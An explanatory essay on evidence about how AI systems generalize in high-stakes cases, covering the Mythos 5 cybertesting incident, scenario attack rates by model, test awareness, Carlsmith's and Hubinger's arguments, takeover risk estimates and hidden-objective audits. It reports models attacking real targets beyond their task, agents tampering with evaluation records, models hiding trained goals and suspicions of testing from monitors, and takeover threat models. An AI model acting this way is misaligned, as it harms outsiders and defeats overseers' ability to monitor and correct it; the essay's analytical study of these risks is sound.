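*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or 21 percent. When Anthropic replayed the most serious run from one point, the model went on to attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with between 0 and 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. These percentages have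 different denominators, and neither is a failure rate for ordinary work, where people seldom give a model a hacking task, an open internet connection and no safeguards. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the behaviour unsurprising given that setup.

Selection affects the public record of incidents more generally. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI investigated this incident after its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Several other companies have disclosed incidents, but outsiders do not know how many similar runs ended without trouble or how many incidents nobody noticed. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts from outside the period in which a separate group of incidents occurred, which could help show how unusual those incidents were.

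Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the attack immediately, according to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a different incident at Anthropic, in which Mythos 5's faulty reasoning made its behaviour look acceptable, so one of the company's monitors would probably have missed it. Motivated reasoning can mislead a monitor much as the silence in Google's training run can, although here the model writes down what it is doing.

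### When a model suspects a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the incident was a fluke. Each scenario began after a model had failed several times at a security exercise, and gave it a chance to attack someone outside the exercise. The table lists how often each of eight models attempted the final step of such an attack, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

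| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
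| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring. A model that holds back mainly because an attack looks too difficult may attack when it becomes more capable or the target is easier.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less than it did, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2 percent of runs. The later models may have become less willing to harm outsiders, or better at noticing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

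Some arithmetic shows when the numbers could settle the matter. Let s be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, a₁ its attack rate in those runs and a₀ its attack rate in the others. Then

observed attack rate = s × a₁ + (1 − s) × a₀.

Mythos 5 suspected a test in 2 percent of runs and attacked in 60 percent of all runs, so its attack rate in runs without suspicion must be between about 59 and 61 percent. A hypothetical later model might attack in 1 percent of all runs. If it suspects a test in 80 percent of them, its attack rate in the remaining runs can be no higher than 5 percent, which would be a real improvement on Mythos 5. If it suspects a test in 99 percent, that rate could be anything up to 100 percent.

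This calculation assumes that models write down their suspicions. When the investigators asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of the time it answered that testing alignment was at least part of the purpose. The question may have given it the idea, or it may have had suspicions that it never wrote down. Runs that arouse suspicion may also differ from the rest, for instance by offering a more obvious temptation, so the low attack rate in the other runs might not apply to them.

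Gemini 4 Argon expressed one such suspicion while considering whether to tamper with a piece of software. It wrote that it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper" and must not do it. Mowshowitz, who quotes the remark, notes that Argon recognizes tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, but that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its behaviour. An aversion to getting caught would explain the remark at least as well as an aversion to sabotage.

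A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make it look worse than it is. In 89 percent of the simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tools were returning made-up results. It may therefore have carried out some of its attacks believing that nobody could get hurt, and it might act differently towards real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat misconduct in such runs as important evidence. The attacks went beyond the task even in a simulation, and in the July incident Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated when they were real.

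## High-stakes cases that cannot be tested in advance

AISI's investigators replayed Mythos 5's attack with simulated tools. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system would take a real chance to seize power must also use simulation, because offering the real chance could cause the disaster the test is meant to prevent. In the August 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the central difficulty in giving AI systems safe goals.

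### The argument in five premises

Combined with non-identifiability, Carlsmith's problem gives the pessimists their main argument:

1. Developers will eventually put AI systems in situations where a system could take control away from people, and will rely on it to refuse.
2. Nobody can safely test a system by offering it such a chance, because a failure might be irreversible.
3. Evidence about what the system would do must therefore come from other, safer cases.
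4. Some goals that fit good conduct in all the safer cases call for taking the chance.
5. Developers have no strong independent reason to think that training avoided those goals.

If all five premises are true, developers can't be confident that the system will refuse the first time, and they may not get a second chance. Carlsmith supplies the first three premises, and the fourth is non-identifiability applied to the worst cases. Optimists mostly reject the fifth because they think inductive bias does give developers such a reason.

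Carlsmith does not think the first three premises are alarming by themselves. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. An AI system also only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one.

But the comparison with Bob relies on more than his own record. Huge numbers of people have had an easy chance to kill a friend, almost none of them took it, and Bob is much like them. No AI system has yet had a real chance to take over the world, so developers have no such population to compare a new one with.

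Carlsmith lists five things that make the problem harder for AI. Developers may be unable to tell whether a system is behaving well even in safe cases, such as when it takes thousands of complicated actions in a field they don't understand. They may recognize bad behaviour and still fail to train it away, as companies have with jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. They can't yet test some safe cases, because nobody can observe today how a system would act in a world where someone had really cured cancer. Safe cases also become scarcer as systems improve, since a sufficiently skilled hacker is dangerous on almost any computer. Finally, the system may be deliberately misleading its testers, and its internal workings are too opaque for them to check. Carlsmith thinks this deception is the hardest problem to deal with, because a scheming system would behave well in tests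 as part of its plan.

Evaluators could get around the second premise by convincing a system that a fake opportunity is real. Carlsmith thinks this would solve much of the problem if it worked reliably, but he doesn't count on it. Models already recognize many tests, and some situations are much harder to fake than to check. If evaluators told a system that someone had factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a codebreaking challenge, the system could ask for the factors and check them by multiplying. Researchers might one day avoid this difficulty by directly altering the model's internal picture of the world, which Carlsmith compares to inducing a convincing hallucination.

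### Football fans and new powers

How well safer cases predict dangerous ones depends on how the two differ. Carlsmith imagines developers who can never test their system with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. The system can press a button to get more computing power, which would help with nearly any task, but the developers don't want it to. They can train it with other people, leaving out fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, and then test it with those fans. If it never presses the button, and it isn't trying to deceive anyone, there is no particular reason to expect trouble with Dolphins fans.

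A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly argues that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The post is about a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The commenter grants that situations where a mistake is fatal differ from other situations, but says they may be similar in the respects that matter.

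Gaining a real opportunity to take power might be a change of this harmless kind, or it might be unlike any change that developers can study safely. Power can corrupt, for example, but a safe experiment can give a system only a little of it. Carlsmith suggests making the change as small as possible by not increasing a system's abilities at the same time as its opportunities. It is easier to predict how a kind person will react to a chance to rob you if they haven't just taken an untried drug that raises intelligence.

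### Are the dangerous cases the open ones?

Some high-stakes cases can be tested in advance. A hospital system that calculates drug doses could kill a patient, but its developers can first try it on thousands of simulated patients. If the simulated patients resemble the real ones, nearly all the goals that fit every test result would lead to the same dose for the next patient.

The acts that pessimists fear most aren't morally puzzling. Carlsmith points out that sabotage, escaping to other computers, harming people and trying to take over the world are "flagrantly contrary to most reasonable instructions". A system that follows instructions in the ordinary sense would refuse to do them, without developers first having to solve any deep problem in ethics.

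However, clear instructions settle only what the system ought to do. A system whose goal is "follow the instructions" would behave the same under supervision as one whose goal is "follow the instructions while someone can enforce them", but the two would behave differently once they could end the supervision. Even a plain instruction therefore leaves open what a system will do in that situation. Mythos 5 occasionally attacked even when told not to.

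In other cases the developers' intention is unclear. A political adviser able to change almost any voter's mind would raise the question of when persuasion becomes manipulation, and existing rules about honest argument were not written for anyone so persuasive. People also disagree about whether someone would survive having their mind copied into a computer. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces some of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplementary material, mentions a dispute over whether an AI might solve problems by uploading people against their will. Carlsmith accepts that a few cases will be philosophically subtle, but expects AI systems that follow instructions to help people find the gaps. A system could also stop and ask if it noticed that the intention was unclear.

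There is still a reason to expect training to leave a system's behavior undetermined in dangerous situations. In everyday work, cooperation is the best policy for a system with almost any long-term goal, since people would otherwise retrain or replace it. A real chance to take control removes that reason to cooperate, so goals that always led to the same behavior can now lead to different behavior. Such a situation is also too dangerous to include in training. In the example of the 24 gaps, the learner went wrong when the missing labels happened to fall on the exceptions. If an AI system has long-term goals, the exceptions would be missing from its training because the same chance to take control that can change its behavior also makes the situation too dangerous to include.

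### What a clean test record can bound

Suppose evaluators run 3,000 independent tests and see no failures. If the system's true failure rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of such a record would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If an AI system completes 3,000 tests without a failure, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. With n tests and no failures, the upper bound is about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million would take three million tests.

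This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is of a kind the tests omitted. The system could fail in all of those situations, and its overall failure rate would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points. 3,000 tests without a failure are compatible with any failure rate in the omitted situations, from zero to 100 percent.

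To bound the failure rate in situations they cannot test, the evaluators need an assumption about how it relates to the rate in situations they did test. If failures are at most ten times as common in the untested situations, the bound there is about 1 percent. If they could be a thousand times as common, the test results give no useful bound.

Experiments like the one with football fans could support such an assumption. Suppose researchers move systems from one kind of safe case to another 20 times, and failures never increase more than tenfold. If the 20 moves are a random sample, the researchers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 14 percent of such moves would cause a larger increase. But all 20 moves were between safe cases, so applying the result to a move from safe to dangerous cases requires a further assumption of the same sort.

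The sum for practical weight shows how much can depend on this. Take a million ordinary open cases, in which the system goes wrong 1 percent of the time at a cost of 1 unit, and ten critical cases, in which it goes wrong 5 percent of the time at a cost of a million:

ordinary: 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 10,000
critical: 10 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 500,000.

The ten critical cases contribute 50 times as much to the total as the million ordinary ones, so eliminating every ordinary mistake would reduce it by only 2 percent. The two contributions would be equal if the critical failure rate were 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent. That is also the upper bound from 3,000 tests without a failure, so the critical cases would contribute no more than the ordinary ones if the bound applied to them. The 5 percent rate is invented, and no test of ordinary cases could show whether the true rate is higher or lower.

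It also matters whether the critical failures are independent. If each of the ten cases carries a separate 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one failure is about 40 percent. If there is instead a 5 percent chance that training produced a goal that fails in all ten cases, and otherwise none fail, the chance of at least one failure is only 5 percent. In the second situation, good conduct in the first case would be strong evidence of good conduct in the other nine, unless the system was waiting for a better opportunity.

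### Hard conditions that had not arrived

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but still expected a substantial failure rate in critical cases. Hubinger would probably have chosen what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical person would want, though it was close.

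Hubinger remained worried because developers had not yet faced the conditions that should make alignment hard. People could still read what a model had done, judge whether it was wrong, and correct the model. That will stop working when models do things too complicated for people to follow. Misaligned personas had appeared, but developers could catch them because the personas wrote their plans in their reasoning and revealed themselves in invented scenarios.

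At the start of 2024, Hubinger described three ways training might produce a model that generalizes badly, and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. The 2025 essay revisits them.

| Threat | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned agent | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% | No new figure; only the easy version had appeared |
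| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks produces misaligned agents | 20–25% | No new figure; still the most worrying |

Hubinger lowered the first estimate because pretrained models had become much larger but still behaved like text predictors, with no sign of their own goals. Hubinger also expects more capable models to hide misalignment better, partly because they may adopt a persona based on their guess at how a superintelligence would behave.

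The argument about long tasks has four steps. First, companies will want AI systems that can do jobs such as running a business for years, and training for such jobs rewards gathering money and influence. Second, enough of this training may turn a model into an agent with lasting goals, whereas a small amount mostly brings out a persona the model already has. Third, most agents with lasting goals would have a reason to fake good behaviour during training, to keep training from changing those goals. Fourth, once an agent is faking, rewards based on results no longer push its goals in any direction, because an agent with almost any goal would produce the same results. This last step is the same as the lamp and button example, except that the agent now knows about the training and acts accordingly.

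Developers had done little training of this kind by November 2025, so the largest of Hubinger's estimates had the least evidence behind it. The attack by Mythos 5 in July 2026 supports part of the argument, if the investigators were right to suspect training that rewards finishing tasks. But Mythos 5 was still trying to complete its assigned task, and the investigation did not identify a lasting goal beyond it.

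### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years.

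On 9 November Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that even the US president could not stop them. He thought the chance would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He did not expect them to go that fast, so he hoped the figure would be much lower, but he thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

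Christiano's reason is that companies use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can, which he worries may lead them to pursue misaligned goals correlated with reward. In Rob Wiblin's summary of the lectures, models trained this way pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and penalizing cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect. Christiano's main example was an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that the agents had tampered with records to get a good score. In Wiblin's summary, the incident followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, but the agents did not treat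 humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

Those missing elements matter a great deal. An agent that wants a high score on its current task would gain little from controlling a government, whereas one that wants as much reward as possible for as long as possible would gain from controlling the people who assign it. Cheating on tests does not show which of these goals training produces. Carlsmith likewise considers it an open question whether rewarding an AI system for lying or cheating would make it try to seize power when it could.

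Christiano also expects the gap between tested and untested conditions to widen quickly. If AI systems take over AI research, each improvement could speed up the next, leaving developers less time to study a system before it gained new powers. According to Infobae, in the two months before the lectures he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50 percent to about two thirds, based on evidence he had low confidence in. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Patel as saying that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if there is no slowdown.

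Other researchers' estimates, several of them collected in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), concern different events.

| Person | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, before September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
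| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control within three years | 15% |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |

Christiano's two figures do not contradict each other, since the second applies only if developers take the fastest route. Amodei's figure could also cover harm by people who misuse AI, which has nothing to do with non-identifiability. Hubinger described the risk from existing models as "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, so his overall estimate is mostly about systems nobody has built yet. Christiano says any such number expresses a subjective opinion. The figures are evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but none of them measures p, the chance of an unintended choice in a critical case.

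### How much error a safe system can tolerate

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will leave AI systems with strange drives that happened to earn reward. They expect a superintelligence to reshape the world to suit those drives, making it worthless to people. In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange and that a world optimized extremely hard for slightly wrong values could be worthless. But he argues that developers can aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, instead of one with perfect values. He thinks such a system can have considerably stranger motives without causing a catastrophe.

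His example is a pair of systems, one with the goal of honesty and the other with the goal of "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to honest behaviour throughout training. The two will behave differently in some cases, but perhaps only in odd hypothetical ones that neither ever encounters. Two honest people also differ slightly on what counts as honest, and we may still trust both of them in an unusual situation. Similarly, image classifiers usually recognize an ordinary cat in an unfamiliar setting, even though carefully altered pictures can fool them in ways that would not fool a person.

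Carlsmith contrasts recognizing a cat with producing the most catlike image possible. The second task requires a far more accurate concept. Suppose a system's idea of an acceptable plan is wrong about one plan in a million. If it checks 1,000 plans that come up in its work, the chance that it misjudges any of them is about 0.1 percent. If it searches 100 million plans for the best one, it misjudges about 100, and a plan it greatly overrates is likely to score highest. A system that uses honesty only to reject dishonest plans is closer to the one that checks 1,000 plans.

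Yet many useful systems will also search. A system told to make as much money as possible might look through the same 100 million plans for the most profitable one that its standard of honesty permits. If that standard wrongly permits 100 dishonest plans, and dishonest plans are more profitable, the search will tend to find one of them. Safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, and Carlsmith counts it among the two biggest difficulties for his approach. The other is deciding how much weight the system should give the prohibition on dishonesty. A system that gives it too little weight will lie when enough is at stake, while one that gives it too much may be so cautious about breaking the rule that it becomes useless.

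Yudkowsky and Soares expect these difficulties to defeat attempts to build a system that accepts correction. Their supplementary material includes a section titled "'Intelligent' (Usually) Implies 'Incorrigible'", where incorrigible means unwilling to accept correction or shutdown. They also argue that a system with many drives will have at least one that is open-ended, which it could always satisfy slightly better with more matter and energy. They respond to the objection that current AI systems are strange mostly in extreme cases by arguing that a superintelligence would constantly meet situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Similarly, evolution shaped human desires in a world without contraception, and those desires led to very different results once people invented it.

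Carlsmith replies that a slight benefit from more power need not lead a system to seize it. The benefit would have to outweigh the system's aversion to doing so and the risk of failing. Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore those deterrents only if they assume that taking over would be very easy. That may be true for a superintelligence, but it is much less plausible for earlier systems, whose options developers can still restrict. Carlsmith also notes that others have tried to show that small errors in the values a system maximizes usually lead to catastrophe, but nobody has shown this for small errors in a system's reasons for refusing power.

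People also disagree about how abruptly the danger will arrive. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that dividing history into a safe period and a fatal one makes all present evidence irrelevant. If progress is continuous, the post argues, smaller accidents will come first and people will have more than one chance to learn from them. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, answers that the book's argument does not need a sudden leap in intelligence, and that its central scenario involves AI systems that can't improve themselves much. Smaller accidents would help people deal with similar failures, but they would help less against a system that behaves well until it can win.

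Carlsmith has the better argument about systems of intermediate ability. He shows that strange motives and imperfect generalization do not by themselves imply catastrophe, so the many wrong goals that fit the training data are not all equally dangerous. But his comparison with image classifiers leaves out inaccurate training signals and deliberate deception. Developers have not eliminated inaccurate signals, as the experiments with mistaken evaluators and the cheating in production training showed, and Carlsmith regards deception as the hardest part of the problem. He also says that systems able to destroy the world must be far more reliable than image classifiers.

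Carlsmith's plan is to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, so that no single step has to be very large. Each step still carries a risk. If each of ten generations had an independent 2 percent chance of going catastrophically wrong, the chance that at least one did would be about 18 percent. Carlsmith therefore wants the early systems to help people learn to build AI whose motives they can control more precisely, before anyone has to rely on a superintelligence with strange motives.

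## Observations that would change the weight

Carlsmith's plan depends on people learning something from each generation of AI that helps them with the next. An observation can help settle the dispute over non-identifiability only if optimists and pessimists gave it different probabilities beforehand.

### Two updates from even odds

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives each view a 50 percent chance of being right. Optimists put the chance that a new model behaves well in ordinary use at 90 percent. Pessimists put it at 60 percent, because a model with a proxy goal would often behave well there too. If the model does behave well, Bayes' rule gives the optimists' view a probability of

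(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

Now take a result that optimists expect at 80 percent and pessimists at 20 percent. If it occurs, the optimists' view rises from 50 percent to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The optimists were less sure of this result than of good behaviour in ordinary use, but it supports their view more because the pessimists thought it unlikely. The optimists gave bad behaviour in ordinary use a 10 percent chance and the pessimists gave it 40 percent, so observing it would have lowered the probability that the optimists are right from 50 percent to 20 percent.

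If a proxy goal stays out of sight in one model's ordinary work, it will probably stay out of sight in other models trained in much the same way. So if ten such models behaved well, the later reports would hardly surprise pessimists. Counting each report as separate evidence would raise the probability of the optimists' view above 98 percent, which is too high.

A surprising result can have several explanations. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) give the example of a new model that interferes with its own shutdown less often than older models did. The new model may care less about surviving, or it may just be less inclined to meddle with procedures that people have set up. The two explanations predict different behavior when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. The researchers therefore recommend changing one feature of a scenario at a time,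 such as whether interfering would work, and measuring how much the model's behavior changes.

They also warn that the way researchers find misconduct can bias comparisons between scenarios. The first versions of their own scenarios usually produced no misconduct, so they had to adjust them until some appeared. If researchers adjust only the version in which the model is under threat, they will probably see less misconduct when they remove the threat, even if the threat never mattered, because they tuned everything else to that version.

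### Do separately trained models agree?

If larger models share human concepts and training attaches their conduct to those concepts, chance should matter less as models grow. Developers could test this by training ten models at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed, and comparing their choices in the same cases that training left open. The results would support optimists if the larger models agreed more often and made the intended choice, and pessimists if large models kept splitting or converged on a proxy.

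The rate of agreement is not enough by itself. If each model independently makes the intended choice with probability q, two models agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

This is 0.82 whether q is 0.9 or 0.1. The researchers therefore have to know the intended choice, which limits the test to cases that people can judge.

Small systems can vary greatly between runs, as the 100 BERT models and the agents in mazes did. The evidence on larger models is indirect. Five open models fell near the same line when Mukherjee and colleagues measured how unsafe advice spreads, which suggests a shared inductive bias. But Järviniemi and colleagues found substantial differences among 23 language models, even for the scenario feature that showed the clearest trend with capability. Neither study trained the same large model repeatedly with different seeds.

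Cost is the main obstacle to repeating the full training process with different random seeds. Developers could repeat only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, starting each time from the same pretrained model, but this would miss any differences that arise by chance in pretraining. Comparing different companies' models is cheaper still, but those models differ in much besides the seed, and they may agree because their graders made the same mistakes.

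### Predictions made before the experiment

Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that developers may eventually have to get a training run right without being able to check the result. They would then need to predict how a model will generalize from how they train it. To test whether anyone can, one group of researchers would choose the training data and the open cases, and another group would write down probabilities before training began. A standard score for each prediction is

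(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Someone who always says 90 percent and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09.

Low scores on unfamiliar kinds of training would undermine the pessimists' premise that developers have no independent reason to expect one goal over another. They would do so even if some of the correct predictions were of bad behaviour, because developers could then avoid the training that causes it. Scores near 0.25 would support the pessimists, as would good scores that got much worse when the researchers changed the model or the type of task.

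So far the results are mixed. Brown and Young could predict preferences from training history in their mazes. On Ye and colleagues' datasets, however, only a language model predicted well, and human researchers did somewhat better than guessing. Hubinger also has hopes for influence functions, a method for estimating which training data led to a given behaviour.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied an easier problem, predicting how a change to the prompt will affect a model that already exists. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30. After they trained models on the results of many such experiments, the models became much better at predicting their own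 reactions, including reactions to kinds of prompt absent from the training.

It is encouraging that a model can learn to predict its own behaviour. However, it did so no better than a different model trained on the same results. Asking a system what it would do in an open case may therefore tell developers nothing that a well-informed outsider couldn't.

### Truth or the evaluator's verdict

To test whether models learn to give true answers or the answers their evaluators believe, researchers could pair one strong model with a series of evaluators, from slightly weaker to much weaker. They would train the model only on questions that the evaluator gets right, then test it on questions that the evaluator gets wrong but whose answers the researchers know. Predictable mistakes in the training labels would make the test uninformative, because even someone who thinks models learn to give true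 answers should expect a model to copy those mistakes.

Overall accuracy could hide a difference in goals. Suppose an evaluator is right about 900 of 1,000 test questions. A model that always gives the evaluator's verdict gets 900 right, and so does a model that tries to give the truth and succeeds 90 percent of the time on every kind of question. But on the 100 questions the evaluator gets wrong, the first gets none right and the second gets 90.

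The researchers would also have to distinguish deference from ignorance. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a simple test. They showed the small open model Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a mark beside one option. The mark was on the correct option for the first 30 and on a wrong one for the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. If its answer changed, the mark had influenced it.

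Evidence would favor the optimists if models kept giving true answers as the gap in ability between them and their evaluators widened, especially if the evaluators were human, since a model can learn about human mistakes from its training text. If models instead increasingly gave the evaluator's answer to questions they could otherwise get right, that would favor the pessimists. Burns and colleagues' experiments give some support to each side, since larger student models copied fewer mistakes but readily repeated an opinion stated in the question.

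### Training that rewards gaining resources

Hubinger worries most about reinforcement learning on long tasks that reward models for gaining money and influence. He mentions Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business. Developers use it to measure models, but training on similar tasks would reward the behaviour that worries him. He wrote in November 2025 that researchers could probably already study the problem in models built for that purpose.

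One experiment would train half the copies of a single well-behaved model on simulated businesses and reward them for the money they had at the end. The other half would use the same computing power to train on equally long tasks where extra resources earned no reward. All the copies would then face situations in which they could gain resources by breaking a rule. The results would support the optimists if both groups behaved equally well however long the training lasted, and the pessimists if the business group broke more rules, particularly when nobody was watching and breaking them would work.

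Järviniemi and colleagues have already built scenarios that could serve as the final test. They varied six features that should matter to a system with a plan, such as whether people would review its actions or were about to replace it, and six that should matter less, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text. In more than 600,000 samples, the two sets of features predicted misconduct about equally well, and the planning features did not become more important in more capable models. The clearest change was that more capable models reacted more strongly when their goals conflicted with people's.

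This is mild evidence for the optimists, since a growing tendency to scheme should have made the planning features matter more. But the researchers are less confident in their comparisons between models than in their results for each model. They also did not vary the training, so the results do not show what rewards for gaining resources would do.

Good conduct in the business group would be weaker evidence than bad conduct, because an agent with a lasting goal might fake good behaviour. Suppose optimists put the chance of good conduct at 90 percent and pessimists put it at 70. If the two views start out equally likely, good conduct would raise the probability that the optimists are right from 50 percent to only about 56, whereas bad conduct would lower it to 25. Investigators could learn more from good conduct if they could also tell why the model behaved well.

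### Reading a goal from inside the model

Two goals can produce the same action through different computations. In Friedl and colleagues' example, the honest agent and the evaluation simulator give all the easy code the same labels, but only the simulator needs to represent the engineer's verdict. If investigators found such a representation and showed that altering it changed the label, they would have evidence about the system's goal that the labels alone cannot provide, without having to put the system in a dangerous situation.

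Hubinger adds that a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in tests, but it is not clear that it would get better at avoiding thoughts of doing so. Looking for such thoughts could still miss a goal that includes an exception for situations in which nobody can stop the system, if nothing in the system's ordinary work causes the network to check for such a situation. Its internal activity would then look just like that of a system without the exception, and only its parameters would differ.

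In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could uncover a hidden goal in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model learned that goal. It first trained on text that included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One bias favored recipes that include chocolate, and another disfavored telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

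*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified it. To do so, they had to recognize that the model's individual oddities had a common cause, the aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

The five remaining biases served as a conflict test, because a model that had read about all 52 and aimed to please reward models would show them, while a model with 47 separate habits would have no reason to. Hubinger reports that the biases left out of the training did appear. He suggests that developers could use the same method to make models behave well, by adding descriptions of a well-behaved AI to the training text and then rewarding only the traits that are easiest to check.

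Anthropic researchers later gave the same challenge to an AI investigator. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that it succeeded in only 13 percent of attempts and tended to fix on an early hypothesis. When many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. The most useful tools were those for reading the model's internals and searching its training data. Success through searching the data is much less direct evidence that anyone can read a goal from a model, because the invented documents in the data almost stated the goal.

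Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the training data away. Their tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models. One turns a snapshot h of the network's internal activity into a description z in ordinary words, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training reduces the error

‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The description therefore has to contain much of the information in the snapshot. AI investigators with this tool could find the hidden aim without any training data. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the tool described this as a known bias of reward models.

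The result is the best evidence in these studies that investigators can read an unstated goal from a model's activity, but it has weaknesses. The tool started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned from the invented documents. A version that read a later layer of the network mentioned individual biases but not the aim behind them. The tool's descriptions also contain false claims, so investigators need to check the descriptions by other means.

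The tool may be more useful for the narrower question of whether a model suspects a test without writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. In seven of these, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, yet the tool found signs of suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts. This could help researchers interpret good conduct after training that rewards gaining resources. But the percentages are useful only for comparing situations, because nobody can observe what the model believed.

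### Goals that people wrote down

Researchers have had clearer success with goals stated in a prompt. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave an open Qwen coding model lists of programming steps. They found 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, whose output revealed the next step before the model began it. When they transferred this output into a program in a different language, the model usually carried out the same step with different code. This shows that the output affected what the model did and was not merely associated with it.

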